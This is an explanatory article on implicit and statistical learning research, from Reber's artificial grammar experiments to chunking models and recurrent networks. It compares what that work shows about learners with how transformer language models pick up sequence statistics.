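# What implicit statistical learning research says about understanding in text-trained models

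## The question and the experiments behind it

Implicit learning is learning how some material is organized without intending to, and without being able to state much of what one has learned. The psychologist Arthur Reber introduced the term in 1967, when he reported an experiment in which participants memorized strings of letters that looked arbitrary but followed hidden rules. Reber then told them that there were rules and asked them to sort new strings by whether they obeyed the rules. They sorted better than chance but could say little about the rules. A vast number of later experiments confirmed this result, according to Perruchet's review *Implicit Learning* (2008). Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years over what it means.

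Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also learn by exposure to sequences, in their case of text. Their answers are fluent and often correct, but people disagree about whether the models understand what they write. Psychologists disagreed in a similar way about Reber's participants. A person who sorts the strings correctly may have grasped the rules or only noticed that certain letters tend to go together, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone. Psychologists devised experiments to separate these two explanations, and with some care, researchers can run the same experiments on models.

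The research was connected with language from the start. *Implicit Learning*, a book chapter on the field's history by Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues, traces the 1967 experiment to a chance meeting between Arthur Reber, then a graduate student, and George Miller, a Harvard psychologist who wrote with the linguist Noam Chomsky on formal grammars. If people rely on such grammars when they speak, it was unclear how children acquire them, because the grammars looked too complex to learn. One response was to suppose that the brain comes with much of the grammar built in. Arthur Reber and Miller wanted to watch the learning happen, using a grammar small enough for an experiment.

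### A small grammar

The rules in these experiments are usually written as a finite-state grammar, a diagram of states joined by labelled arrows. Every path from the start to a permitted exit spells a well-formed string. The grammar below is the standard one, which Reber and Allen used in 1978 and many others have used since. *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning* (Redington and Chater, 1996) lists its strings in the letters M, R, S, V and X, though most studies use T instead of S.

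| State | Letters that may come next, and where they lead | May the string end here? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | M to state 1; V to state 2 | No |
| 1 | S back to state 1; V to state 3 | No |
| 2 | X to state 1; X to state 4 | No |
| 3 | S to state 5; R to state 2 | Yes |
| 4 | R back to state 4; M to state 5 | Yes |
| 5 | None | Yes |

Following the arrows from the start and writing down the letter on each one produces a string. In MSSVS, for example, M leads to state 1, each of the next two S's loops back to state 1, V leads to state 3, and the last S leads to state 5, where the string has to end. Taking the loop only once and leaving state 3 by R instead of S leads through state 2 to state 4, where the string can end, which gives MSVRX. A path that starts with V can go through states 2, 1 and 3 to state 5, which gives VXVS.

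MXVS is ill-formed, because no arrow labelled X leaves state 1. X never follows M in this grammar, so even without the diagram, a person who has only noticed which pairs of letters occur will find the string odd. SSVS is harder to reject, because all three of its pairs (SS, SV and VS) occur in MSSVS. Its only fault is that no string may begin with S. State 2 adds a further complication, since two arrows labelled X leave it. After VX the path may have reached state 1 or state 4, and any letter except another X may follow.

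### What people learn from the strings

Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) used this grammar and a typical procedure in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*. They told volunteers they were in a simple memory experiment and showed one group twenty well-formed strings of three to six letters, for five seconds each, six times. The volunteers learned only afterwards that a complex set of rules governed the order of the letters. They then went through fifty strings twice, half of them well-formed, and judged whether each followed the rules. They got 65% right, about the usual score for such experiments, where guessing would give 50%. A second group also memorized twenty rule-breaking strings, shown in red, and scored 60%, though it had twice as many strings to remember.

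Scoring fifteen points above chance shows a modest amount of knowledge, and some of that knowledge may not be about the grammar. Five of the twenty-five well-formed test strings had also appeared in training. A person who recognized those five and guessed at the other forty-five would score 55% on average. Untrained people also sometimes score above 50%. Redington and Chater found five studies that had tested people with no relevant training, and in two of them (one was their own) these people got 56 or 57% right, possibly because they learned something during the test.

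Someone who guesses both times they see a string is as likely to be wrong both times as to be wrong only the first time. The volunteers of Dienes and colleagues were wrong both times more often than they were wrong only the first time, which suggests that they had formed some mistaken ideas about the strings along with the correct ones.

Psychologists call knowledge explicit when the learner can report it. Implicit knowledge is like a native speaker's command of grammar, in that the speaker notices at once that a sentence is wrong but may not know which rule it breaks. To find out which kind their volunteers had, Dienes and colleagues asked them how they had decided and what rules they thought the strings followed, then applied those rules to the test strings. The stated rules could not account for the volunteers' scores. This does not show that the volunteers were unaware of what they knew,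 since people may leave things out of a report. Paul Reber and colleagues consider a complete lack of awareness essentially impossible to prove.

A second line of research began in the 1990s. Saffran and colleagues proposed the term statistical learning for infants' ability to discover the words in a continuous artificial language. Perruchet and Pacton (2006), in *Implicit learning and statistical learning*, point out that the two fields have much in common, since learners in both are given structured material without being told to learn it, and learn from exposure alone. The fields differ largely in where they start. Reber began with a grammar and asked whether people had acquired it, while researchers in statistical learning begin with how often and in what order items occur together, and ask how much a learner can get from that.

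### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, and computes a penalty:

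penalty = −log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

Suppose a network is learning the small grammar, one letter at a time, from the string MSSVS. It has processed M, and the next letter is S. If the network gave S a probability of 10%, the penalty is 2.3 (with natural logarithms). If it gave S 50%, the penalty is 0.7. The program works out which slight change to each weight would lower the penalty, makes those changes and goes on to the next letter. V can also follow M, so a network that was certain of S would get a very large penalty on strings where V came next. Over many strings, the penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities match the proportions in which the two letters follow M.

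Developers of large models repeat this over trillions of tokens. At this stage, as in the memorizing phase of Reber's experiment, nobody gives rules of grammar or marks sentences as ill-formed, but the model differs in getting a correction at every token. Developers then usually train the model further, on sample answers or on answers that people or programs have scored, so that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing a text. This further training, which changes the model's weights, is called fine-tuning.

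A model's weights don't change after training, but it can still pick up a pattern from its prompt, the text that a user gives it. This is called in-context learning. If the prompt contains twenty strings from the grammar and a question about another string, the answer can depend on those twenty, because the network computes its probabilities from everything in the prompt. Since the weights stay the same, the twenty strings have no effect on a new conversation that doesn't include them.

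Researchers can therefore adapt Reber's experiment to machines in two ways, which test different things. They can train a network on the strings and then test it without them, to find out what has gone into the weights. If they instead list the strings in a prompt, the model can still consult them while it judges the new ones, as if Reber's participants had kept the list in front of them. Success with the strings in the prompt is therefore little evidence of what a model would retain.

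The same care is needed about how the people in a comparison learned. *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* tested networks and 56 people on four artificial grammars. Each string turned green if the person had classified it correctly and red if not, so people could learn from their mistakes, whereas Reber's participants learned only from well-formed strings.

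### Five abilities in place of "understanding"

Two people can agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it understands, because "understands" covers several things. Asking about five abilities is more useful, because a researcher can test each one without assuming the others.

1. Sorting new items correctly. A learner who has seen neither MSVS nor MXVS accepts the first and rejects the second.
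2. Transferring to new symbols. If B replaces M, D replaces S and C replaces V, then MSSVS becomes BDDCD. The test is whether someone who trained on the old letters can sort strings in the new ones.
3. Using the knowledge for a different task. Dienes and colleagues showed their volunteers the beginnings of strings and asked, letter by letter, what could come next. Those who had trained on well-formed strings alone got 64% of these questions right, close to their score for sorting whole strings.
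4. Stating it. The learner can say what the rules are, and the stated rules sort the strings about as well as the learner does.
5. Knowing when it can be trusted. The learner is more confident when right than when wrong. People can fail at this while sorting quite well: *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey, quotes an experiment in which people who said that they were literally guessing scored 65%. The figure comes from only ten people, whose scores varied widely.

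None of these abilities guarantees the rest. Native speakers are very good at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but bad at stating the rules. People can also know a rule and fail to apply it. Dienes and colleagues cite an experiment in which Stanley and others gave people a rule for controlling a simulated system. Following the rule would have produced almost perfect performance, but they reached only 60%. They could presumably have recited the rule, but they cannot have been applying it consistently. Likewise, a model may state a rule correctly and then break it in the next paragraph, or always follow a rule but describe it incorrectly.

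A person deciding whether to rely on a model mostly needs to know which of the five it has, and for what material, even if real understanding is more than all five together. Later sections test each one separately.

### Three senses of "abstract"

Reber claimed more than a list of abilities. He and Lewis wrote in 1977 that people acquire "an unconscious abstract representation of the structure in the information given". This makes two separate claims, that the knowledge is unconscious and that it is abstract. The second has caused a good deal of confusion, because almost any learning is abstract in some sense. Redington and Chater distinguish three senses of the word.

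The most trivial kind of abstraction is coding letters as letters. A person who sees an M, and not just a pattern of light and dark, has abstracted from the marks on the screen. Nobody in the field disputes that people do this. The counterpart in a language model is tokenization, in which software splits text into tokens before any learning begins.

Knowledge can also be abstract in the sense that it combines information from many training items. Suppose a participant remembers just one random pair of letters from each string. The pairs will still reflect the grammar, because each came from a well-formed string, and they will help in the test, because ill-formed strings often contain a pair that the grammar forbids. Together, the pairs form a rough summary of the whole set, though the participant never tried to summarize anything. Even the researchers furthest from Reber's position, including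 Perruchet, accept that people learn this way. It would be just as odd to deny that a language model does, since its weights are the joint result of all its training text.

The dispute is over whether what people learn depends on the particular symbols. Reber holds that people learn the structure itself and can apply it to different sets of letters. The opposing view is that they store whole strings, or fragments of two or three letters, so their knowledge remains tied to M, V and X. From here on, "abstract" without qualification means independent of the symbols. The obvious test for abstract knowledge is whether people can transfer what they learned to new letters, but Redington and Chater argue that success does not settle the matter, since a person could store only fragments and work out during the test how the new letters correspond to the old ones.

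Reber and Lewis had also looked for evidence that people go beyond their training strings when the letters stay the same. A training set is only a sample of the strings that a grammar can produce, so some pairs of letters will be more or less common in the sample than in the full set. They reasoned that people who have acquired the grammar should be sensitive to how common a pair is in the full set, while people who have only pooled their training strings should be sensitive to how common it was in those strings. The data favoured the grammar, and Reber was still citing them in 1989 as a main support for his view. Perruchet considers the logic sound, and the same reasoning would apply to a model and its sample of text. But he and his colleagues traced the result to flaws in the procedure, and found that people were sensitive to the frequencies of the pairs they had actually seen.

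## How learners pick up statistics from sequences

People in grammar experiments respond to how often pairs of letters occurred in the strings they saw, though they presumably don't count the pairs deliberately. Psychologists have mainly considered three explanations. Learners might estimate how likely each item is to follow the one before it. They might store groups of items and forget the groups that don't recur. Or they might keep predicting the next item and adjust when they are wrong, which is also how a language model learns.

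### Transitional probability

Speakers don't reliably pause between words, so a baby has to discover where one word stops and the next begins. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants can do this from the order of the syllables alone. The useful quantity is the transitional probability, which is the chance that Y comes next when X has just occurred:

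P(Y | X) = count(XY) / count(X)

In "pretty baby", *pre* predicts *ty* better than *ty* predicts *ba*, because many different words can follow "pretty".

The infants heard two minutes of synthetic speech in a monotone, with no pauses or stresses. It consisted of four invented words, *tupiro*, *golabu*, *bidaku* and *padoti*, each repeated 45 times in random order, except that no word came twice in a row. The syllable *bi* occurred 45 times and *da* followed it every time, so P(da | bi) = 45/45 = 1. The syllable *ku* also occurred 45 times, but any of the three other words could come next. *Pa* followed it about 15 times, so P(pa | ku) is about 1/3, and this drop in probability marks the end of the word.

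The researchers then repeated one three-syllable string for as long as the infant faced a blinking light. The 24 infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to words and 8.85 seconds to nonwords, which had the same syllables in an order they had never heard. Infants often attend longer to what is new to them, so the difference suggests that they had learned something. Some infants had heard a different language, in which the nonwords were the words, so a preference for certain sounds can't explain the result.

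An infant could pass this test just by noticing that a pair of syllables was new. In a second experiment, with 24 other infants and new words, Saffran and her colleagues therefore used part-words such as *pigola*, which joins the end of *daropi* to the start of *golatu*. The infants had heard *pigola* in the stream, but they still listened longer to part-words (7.60 seconds) than to words (6.77 seconds). But they had heard each part-word only about a third as often as each word, so they might have been responding to frequency alone. In *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998) made some words more common than others so that the part-words in the test were as frequent as the words. Infants again listened longer to the part-words.

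Aslin and Saffran (2025) describe the original experiment as a test of unsupervised learning, or learning from mere exposure. Language models begin their training in much the same way.

This does not show that the infants computed probabilities. Perruchet warns that inferring that they did may repeat the mistake of the early researchers who saw behaviour that fitted a rule and concluded that people had abstracted it. There is also more than one statistic to consider. In English, *u* nearly always follows *q*, but the letter before a *u* is rarely *q*, so the probability depends on the direction. Perruchet and a colleague compared several measures and found that people were more sensitive to one that combines both directions, at least in the task they used. Most of these measures rise and fall together, and few experiments have separated them.

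### Chunks that survive forgetting

*PARSER* (Perruchet and Vinter, 1998) explains the same results without probabilities. It starts from the observation that people who copy out a meaningless string of consonants tend to break it into groups of two to four letters. At first the groups are largely arbitrary. But a group of syllables from inside a word will recur more often than one that spans a word boundary, so if people forget whatever doesn't recur, they will be left with the words.

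Their computer program, PARSER, repeats four steps:

1. Take the next one, two or three units from the stream, choosing the number at random.
2. If this group is new, store it with a strength of 1 and add 0.5 to the strength of each unit in it. If it is already in the store, add 0.5 to its own strength.
3. Subtract 0.05 from every stored unit, to imitate forgetting. Subtract a further 0.005 from other units that share a syllable with the group, to imitate interference between similar memories.
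4. Delete any group whose strength has fallen to zero. Groups with a strength of at least 1 can serve as single units the next time the program reaches step 1.

In one run, the stream began *tutibudutabatutibupatu*, and PARSER cut it into *tuti*, *buduta*, *batu*, *tibupa* and *tu*, none of which is a word of the language. Later it joined *ba*, *bupa* and *da* into *babupada*, which crosses a word boundary. A new group disappears within 20 steps if it doesn't recur. After 2,730 syllables, the six words of the language had strengths between 36 and 49, and the only other groups of any strength were two pairs of whole words, both with strengths close to 1. Over 100 runs, the six words became the strongest units after 2,064 syllables on average, fewer than the 4,536 that adults heard in the experiment Perruchet and Vinter were simulating.

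PARSER can also learn from very little input. In another experiment by Saffran and colleagues, adults heard the language in the background while making a picture with a colouring program, and later picked the real word from a pair 58.6% of the time. PARSER matched this after processing only 3% of the stream. That score requires little learning. As Perruchet and Vinter point out, a person who had learned just one of the six words, and guessed whenever it wasn't in the pair, would average 58.3%.

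To simulate the infants, Perruchet and Vinter had to raise PARSER's forgetting rate from 0.05 to 0.08, because the language had only four words and pairs of them recurred so often that PARSER stored the pairs as units. With the higher rate, after the 540 syllables that the infants heard, PARSER had stored at least one of the two test words in 93 of 100 runs and a part-word in none. Perruchet and Vinter suspect that this version would fail on real speech to infants, which contains over a thousand different words, because it would forget most of them before they recurred. They suggest replacing the constant rate of forgetting with one that starts fast and then slows.

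An earlier theory, competitive chunking, already had forgetting of this kind. Servan-Schreiber (1990), in *Classification of Dot Patterns with Competitive Chunking*, gives the strength of a chunk as the sum of all its past uses, each of which fades separately:

strength = Σ Tᵢ^(−d)

Here Tᵢ is the time since the i-th use, and d sets how fast the uses fade. With d = 0.5, a chunk that the learner used 4 and 9 steps ago has a strength of 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83. After another hundred steps without use it is down to 0.19, but it never reaches zero. (This is not the measure that psychologists call chunk strength, which is the average number of times that the pairs and triples in a test string occurred in training, and which will matter later as a confound.)

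When a string arrives, the model tries to cover it with chunks it already has. The chance of retrieving a chunk depends on the summed strength s of its parts:

p(retrieval) = (1 − e^(−cs)) / (1 + e^(−cs))

With c = 0.5, a summed strength of 2 gives a 46% chance, and a strength of 4 gives 76%. Overlapping chunks compete, and the winners gain strength while the losers weaken. The process then repeats with the winners as parts. If the string still consists of several parts at the end, the model may store a new chunk that joins the two strongest parts.

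A string is more familiar when fewer parts remain, with a familiarity of e^(1−n) for n parts. A model with the right chunks can turn MSVS, a well-formed string from the small grammar, into (MS)(VS) and then into a single chunk, with a familiarity of 1. In the ill-formed MXVS, the model can't join the M to the rest because MX never occurred in training. At least two parts remain, so the familiarity is at most 0.37. The model can therefore reject the string without storing any rule about what may follow M. It can even learn too well to match human performance. *Two ways of learning associations* (Boucher and Dienes, 2003) cites an earlier simulation in which the model got around 80% of strings right with c = 0.5, while people got around 65%.

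*The formation of structurally relevant units in artificial grammar learning* (Perruchet, Vinter and colleagues, 2002) provides some direct evidence of how people's chunks develop. In the study, 78 adults read strings from a grammar and marked with a slash where each one naturally divided, before and after studying such strings. They divided the strings into as many pieces afterwards as before, but used fewer different pieces, as one would expect if recurring pieces displace the rest.

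### Predicting the next item

The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman introduced the simple recurrent network in 1990. It has an input unit for every letter, an output unit for every letter, and a layer of hidden units between them. It also has context units, which hold a copy of the hidden units' previous values. In a simplified form of the equations that Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021) give in *A Dual Simple Recurrent Network Model for Chunking and Abstract Processes*, the network computes:

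hidden(t) = f(W · input(t) + U · hidden(t−1))

output(t) = f(V · hidden(t))

W, U and V are tables of weights, and f converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the string is MSVS. The program sets the input unit for M to 1 and the other input units to 0, then computes a value for every output unit as the network's prediction of the next letter. The next letter is S, so the output for S should have been 1 and the others 0. The difference is the error, and the program uses a procedure called back-propagation to change each weight slightly to reduce it. The program then copies the hidden values to the context units and moves on to S. The hidden units now receive both S and a trace of M.

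The trace lets the network use more than the last letter. According to Boucher and Dienes, it first becomes sensitive to one preceding item, then to two, and so on. They also describe how Elman trained a network on a long sequence of speech sounds that formed English words. The network predicted the next sound well inside a word and poorly at the end of one, so its errors marked the word boundaries, even though it had no list of words.

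A recurrent network's knowledge is spread over all its weights, which allows it to represent, as a store of chunks can't, that different letters lead to the same state. In the small grammar, M, S and X can each lead to state 1, after which S or V can follow. A chunking model has to store MS, MV, SS, SV, XS and XV separately, with nothing to connect them. A recurrent network can produce much the same hidden values after all three letters, and then needs to learn only once what may follow. Cleeremans and colleagues found in 1989 that a trained network's hidden values formed clusters that corresponded to the states of the grammar. Boucher and Dienes add that the network does not in general contain an explicit copy of the grammar's diagram.

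When people learn a sequence, their responses depend on only the last few events. Perruchet cites an experiment by Cleeremans and McClelland in which people responded as quickly as they could to a patterned sequence of events. Even after 60,000 trials, their responses showed no sign of depending on the event four steps back.

### Networks and people on the same four grammars

Early studies often trained networks on far more strings than any volunteer sees, in several cases 60,000. The experiment with 56 people and coloured feedback, mentioned in the first section, was an attempt at a fairer comparison. Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues report in a preprint, *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (2019), that people saw 480 strings and the networks 500, once each.

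Two of the grammars were finite-state. In the other two, letters were paired (P with T, and N with H), and the second half of a string consisted of the partners of the letters in the first half. One grammar kept the order, so that PPN was followed by TTH, and the other reversed it, so that PPN was followed by HTT. Knowing which letters tend to be neighbours helps little with such strings, because the learner has to compare letters that are some distance apart.

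Alamia and colleagues compared two kinds of network. A feedforward network received the whole string at once. It had separate input units for each position, so what it learned about an M in first place did not automatically apply to an M in third place. A recurrent network received one letter at a time and used the same weights at every step. On three of the grammars, the recurrent networks' learning curves were clearly closer to people's. On the fourth, the harder of the two finite-state grammars, people did poorly and the two kinds of network matched them about equally well. The recurrent networks also scored higher than the feedforward ones on all ten finite-state grammars the researchers tried, though their lead shrank as the grammars became more complex.

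For each kind of network, Alamia and colleagues picked the one of 120 combinations of settings whose final score was closest to people's. That selection accounts for some of the resemblance, but the feedforward networks still fell short of matching people. A bigger limitation is that both kinds of network learned from being told whether each string was correct, not from predicting the next letter. The result is therefore evidence that people process strings in order, but it is little evidence about whether they learn by prediction.

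Alamia and colleagues also propose that feedforward networks better model implicit learning, while recurrent networks better model explicit learning. This seems weakly supported because it depends a good deal on the contrast between the two finite-state grammars. People did better on a questionnaire about the easier grammar, but nobody could state any rules of either one.

### What transformers do with similar input

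Current language models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network. Training minimizes the penalty from the first section, averaged over all N tokens of the text:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This average is the cross-entropy loss. On the infants' stream of syllables, a model that gives each of the twelve syllables a probability of 1/12 has a loss of log 12, or 2.48. The best possible model gives the right syllable a probability of 1 inside a word, for a penalty of zero, and 1/3 at the start of a word, for a penalty of log 3, or 1.10. One syllable in three starts a word, so its average loss is 0.37. Its predictions equal the transitional probabilities, count(XY)/count(X). The same is true on any text for the best model that can use only the preceding token. A learner that only reduces its prediction errors can therefore end up with the same probabilities as one that counts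 pairs and divides.

A recurrent network has to compress the whole preceding sequence into its hidden units, while a transformer keeps a separate set of numbers for every earlier token in its context. At each position, components called attention heads compute how much information to take from each earlier position.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that two such heads can work together to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose the text so far is *bi da ku pa do ti bi*. A head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of *da* is marked "preceded by *bi*". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, matches the current token, *bi*, to the record at *da* and raises the probability that *da* comes next. If there are several matches, it can average over them. When *ku* has been followed by *pa* twice and by *go* once, the average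 gives *pa* a probability of 2/3 and *go* 1/3. This is count(XY)/count(X) again, this time for the text in the prompt.

Benjamin Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, studied how transformers acquire this ability. They trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol. Each sequence came from a new chain with its own probabilities, so memorizing one chain's probabilities did not help. The models began by giving all symbols equal probability, then predicted whatever symbol was common in the sequence so far, regardless of the current one. Later they switched quite suddenly to using how often each symbol had followed the current one, a change that the simpler strategy seemed to delay.

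In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) set a task closer to Reber's. Each prompt contained strings from one randomly generated finite automaton, a machine much like the diagram of the small grammar, and the model had to predict how strings from that automaton continue. Transformers did better than recurrent networks and several newer designs. They appeared to rely on heads that match the last several tokens instead of only the last one. Adding such heads to other networks improved their performance on this task and on ordinary text.

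In both studies, training stored a procedure for gathering statistics in the weights, and the statistics themselves came from the prompt. None of the psychological models divides learning this way. PARSER and Elman's network learn about a language by changing their stored strengths or weights.

### Where the predictions differ

All these learners learn to favour sequences that recur, without being given a rule. In their basic form, they also tie what they learn about a language to its particular letters or syllables, although researchers have extended the recurrent network to allow transfer. Since the learners have so much in common, ordinary test scores rarely distinguish them. For example, chunking can also produce the result of the 1998 infant experiment, which looks like good evidence for transitional probabilities. Perruchet notes that interference between overlapping chunks is enough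 to make their strengths follow transitional probabilities.

One result counts against PARSER. Adults in Saffran and colleagues' experiment did better on words with high transitional probabilities (79%) than on the others (72%), and PARSER did not reproduce this difference. Perruchet and Vinter speculate that people may have used the very common syllable *bu* as a landmark.

Boucher and Dienes looked for situations in which competitive chunking and the recurrent network make different predictions. In their first experiment, N followed D twice as often as V did, and the same was true after F. A recurrent network learns to predict N more strongly, so it should score strings with the more common pairs higher, while a chunking model stores both kinds of pair and accepts either. Nine people judged strings that were all well-formed, and the test was scored so that a preference for the more common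 pairs would push the result below 50%. They averaged 51%. A control group of nine got 59% on an ordinary test, so people did learn from these strings. Boucher and Dienes ran the recurrent network with 600 combinations of settings, and none produced results within the margin of error of the human scores on the two tests.

The second experiment tested forgetting. The pair BV occurred only in the first half of training, and in the second half some people saw BX instead. A recurrent network that learns to predict X after B largely forgets that V followed B, a weakness called catastrophic forgetting. The chunking model keeps both pairs, and people again behaved like the chunking model.

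In *New evidence for chunk-based models in word segmentation*, Perruchet, Poulin-Charronnat and colleagues (2014) taught people two artificial languages in turn to test whether learners store chunks or track transitional probabilities. The words of the first language reappeared in the second as sequences that straddled word boundaries. Learners who had stored the old words as chunks should keep dividing the new stream in the wrong places, whereas learners who tracked transitional probabilities should come to prefer the new words. People chose the new words less often than chance, as the chunk-based model PARSER had predicted.

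These experiments favour chunking as an account of how people learn, at least for short strings and brief exposure, though the groups in the first were small and Perruchet helped to devise the model that performed best in the last. They also suggest caution in interpreting a transformer's probabilities. A transformer that has learned its training statistics well will give DN twice the probability of DV, as the recurrent network does. If researchers treat a string's probability as the model's judgment of whether it is well-formed, the model will seem to prefer some correct strings to others merely because they are more common, which the people in Boucher and Dienes's experiment did not do. Whether a transformer forgets earlier strings should depend on whether they are in the prompt or were learned in training. If all the strings are in the prompt, an induction head can find BV as easily as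 BX, so the later pair need not erase the earlier one. If the model instead learns the two halves one after the other by changing its weights, it is vulnerable to the same kind of interference as Elman's network.

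## What a correct judgment shows about the knowledge behind it

Suppose someone studies MSSVS, MSVRX and VXVS, which are all well-formed in the small grammar, and then correctly accepts MSVS, a string they have never seen. They may have learned some of the grammar's rules, or they may only remember that MS, SV and VS came up often. MSVS may also remind them of MSSVS, which has just one more S. A correct answer fits all three explanations, and so does the usual score of about 65%, so psychologists had to design their test strings carefully to tell the explanations apart.

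### Sorting strings without a grammar

Memory for fragments is the easiest explanation to make precise. Chunk strength averages how often a test string's pairs and triples occurred in training. In the three training strings, the pairs MS, SV and VS each occur twice, while SS, VR, RX, VX and XV each occur once. MSVS contains MS, SV and VS, so its average for pairs alone is (2 + 2 + 2)/3 = 2.

| Test string | Well-formed? | How often each pair occurred in training | Mean for pairs | Mean for pairs and triples |
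|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVS | Yes | MS 2, SV 2, VS 2 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| SSVS | No | SS 1, SV 2, VS 2 | 1.67 | 1.40 |
| MSVV | No | MS 2, SV 2, VV 0 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| VXM | Yes | VX 1, XM 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A person who accepted every string with a mean pair strength above 1.8 would sort the first three strings correctly without knowing anything about states and arrows. But they would wrongly reject VXM. The grammar allows it (V leads to state 2, X to state 4 and M to state 5), but XM never occurred in training, so VXM has a lower chunk strength than either of the ill-formed strings.

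Ordinary tests contain too few strings like VXM to matter. Knowlton and Squire (1996) point out in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition of Both Abstract and Exemplar-Specific Information* that well-formed test strings normally have higher chunk strength than ill-formed ones. In *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) went through a typical test of fifty strings and found only one ill-formed string that would fool someone who knew just the permitted pairs and the permitted first letters.

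They then tested whether pairs are enough in practice, using the same grammar with T in place of S. Of 89 psychology students, 59 studied twenty well-formed strings for ten minutes. The other thirty studied only a list of 51 separate pairs, such as VX and RR, in roughly the same proportions as in the strings. On the test, the students who had studied strings got about 62% right and those who had studied pairs got 57%. But some test strings were ill-formed only because of their first letter, and a list of pairs doesn't show which letters can start a string. Without those test strings, the scores were 59% and 61%, respectively.

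So a person can reach roughly the usual score by knowing only pairs. This doesn't prove that the students who studied strings did it that way. The students with the list had an extra hint, because they were told that half of the test strings consisted entirely of listed pairs.

A further experiment tested students who had all studied whole strings. Some of the ill-formed test strings, such as VXXV, contained a pair the grammar never produces. Others, such as MVXV, contained only permitted pairs, but one was in the wrong place (in this grammar, VX can only begin a string). Perruchet and Pacteau took the percentage of ill-formed strings that students rejected and subtracted the percentage of well-formed strings they rejected by mistake, so guessing gives a score of zero. Students scored 19.6 on the forbidden pairs and only 7.0 on the misplaced ones. Students who had studied random strings scored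 about zero, so those who had studied grammatical strings had learned a little about where the pairs belong, though most of this knowledge seemed to concern the start of the string.

Reber replied to results like these that people may know the pairs because they know the grammar, as his experiment with Lewis seemed to show. People in that experiment rearranged scrambled letters into well-formed strings. How often they produced each pair correlated 0.72 with its frequency in the grammar's full set of strings, but only 0.04 with its frequency in the strings they had studied. Perruchet and Pacteau give two explanations that don't require knowledge of the grammar. First, pair frequencies varied much less in the studied strings, with about a ninth of the variance they had in the full set, which makes a high correlation hard to get. Second, the scrambled strings were ones that Reber and Lewis had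 left out of training, so letters that were scarce in training were plentiful in the scrambled strings. This alone would push people towards pairs that were scarce in training.

### Similarity to whole strings

The psychologist Lee Brooks had argued since 1978 that people judge a new string by its resemblance to particular strings they remember. In 1992 he and John Vokey tested this with strings that varied separately in whether they were well-formed and whether they were close to a training string. According to the psychologists Bailey and Pothos, they measured closeness by counting the letters that differ. The ill-formed MXVS is very close to VXVS, since only the first letter differs, while the well-formed MSVS differs from VXVS in two letters. People were more likely to accept a string if it was well-formed, and also more likely to accept it if it was close to a training string.

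However, a string that differs from a training string by only one letter shares most of its letter pairs and triples. In *The information acquired during artificial grammar learning*, Knowlton and Squire (1994) balanced the test so that similar and dissimilar strings had the same chunk strength. Similarity then had no effect on people's judgments.

This is strong evidence against whole-string memory as the usual explanation, though such memory may still matter when people see a few strings many times. Vokey and Brooks (1994), in *Fragmentary knowledge and the processing-specific control of structural sensitivity*, also rejected the idea that fragments explain everything, partly because people can sort strings written in new letters, where the letter pairs they saw before don't directly help.

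Researchers can use the same method to look for rules. In their 1996 experiment, Knowlton and Squire used well-formed and ill-formed test strings with nearly equal chunk strength (7.2 and 7.0 on average). People judging by chunk strength alone should have accepted both about equally often, but the 18 people without memory problems accepted 63.5% of the well-formed strings and 41.5% of the ill-formed ones. Eleven patients with amnesia gave similar answers.

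Chunk strength mattered too, but only for ill-formed strings. People accepted 55% of these when chunk strength was high and 28% when it was low, compared with 65% and 63% of well-formed strings. Knowlton and Squire took this as a sign that people learn both fragments and something about the rules.

But if most of a string's pairs are common, one forbidden pair barely lowers their average frequency, while a person may reject the string because of it. People seem to have done this. Among ill-formed strings with high chunk strength, they accepted 43% of those with a forbidden fragment and 60% of those that only had a permitted fragment in the wrong place, not far below the 65% for well-formed strings. Forbidden fragments can't explain all the results, because at low chunk strength people accepted 42% of the strings with misplaced fragments and 63% of the well-formed ones. But Knowlton and Squire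 point out that people could have learned fragments longer than three letters, or found some fragments more memorable than others. Their experiment shows that people know more than the average frequency of pairs and triples, but it doesn't show that they know rules.

### Symmetry

A finite-state grammar is not a good place to look for rules, because the permitted fragments capture most of its structure. Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries*, make this point and use a different kind of pattern. Chinese tradition divides the tones of Mandarin syllables into two classes, called ping and ze. The researchers made strings of ten syllables in which the second half reversed the class of every syllable in the first half. If the first half was

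ze ping ping ze ping

then the second half was

ping ze ze ping ze

A finite-state device's only memory is its current state. To check the second half of such a string, it would need a different state at the midpoint for each possible first half. A first half of five syllables requires 2⁵ = 32 states, and one of n syllables requires 2ⁿ, so no single device can handle strings of every length. A learner who can hold the first half in memory and compare the second half with it needs only one rule.

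Seventeen Chinese students and seventeen Western students who were learning Chinese heard 48 of these strings three times each. They then judged new strings, half of which broke the pattern in two places. Chunk strength was the same for both kinds of test string, and no test string had the same pattern of repeated elements as a training string. The Chinese students got 54% right and the Western students 53%. Both scores were reliably above chance, but a learner who had firmly grasped the rule would have done far better. In two further experiments, Ling and colleagues tested symmetry directly against chunks, and Chinese participants favoured symmetry more than Western participants did.

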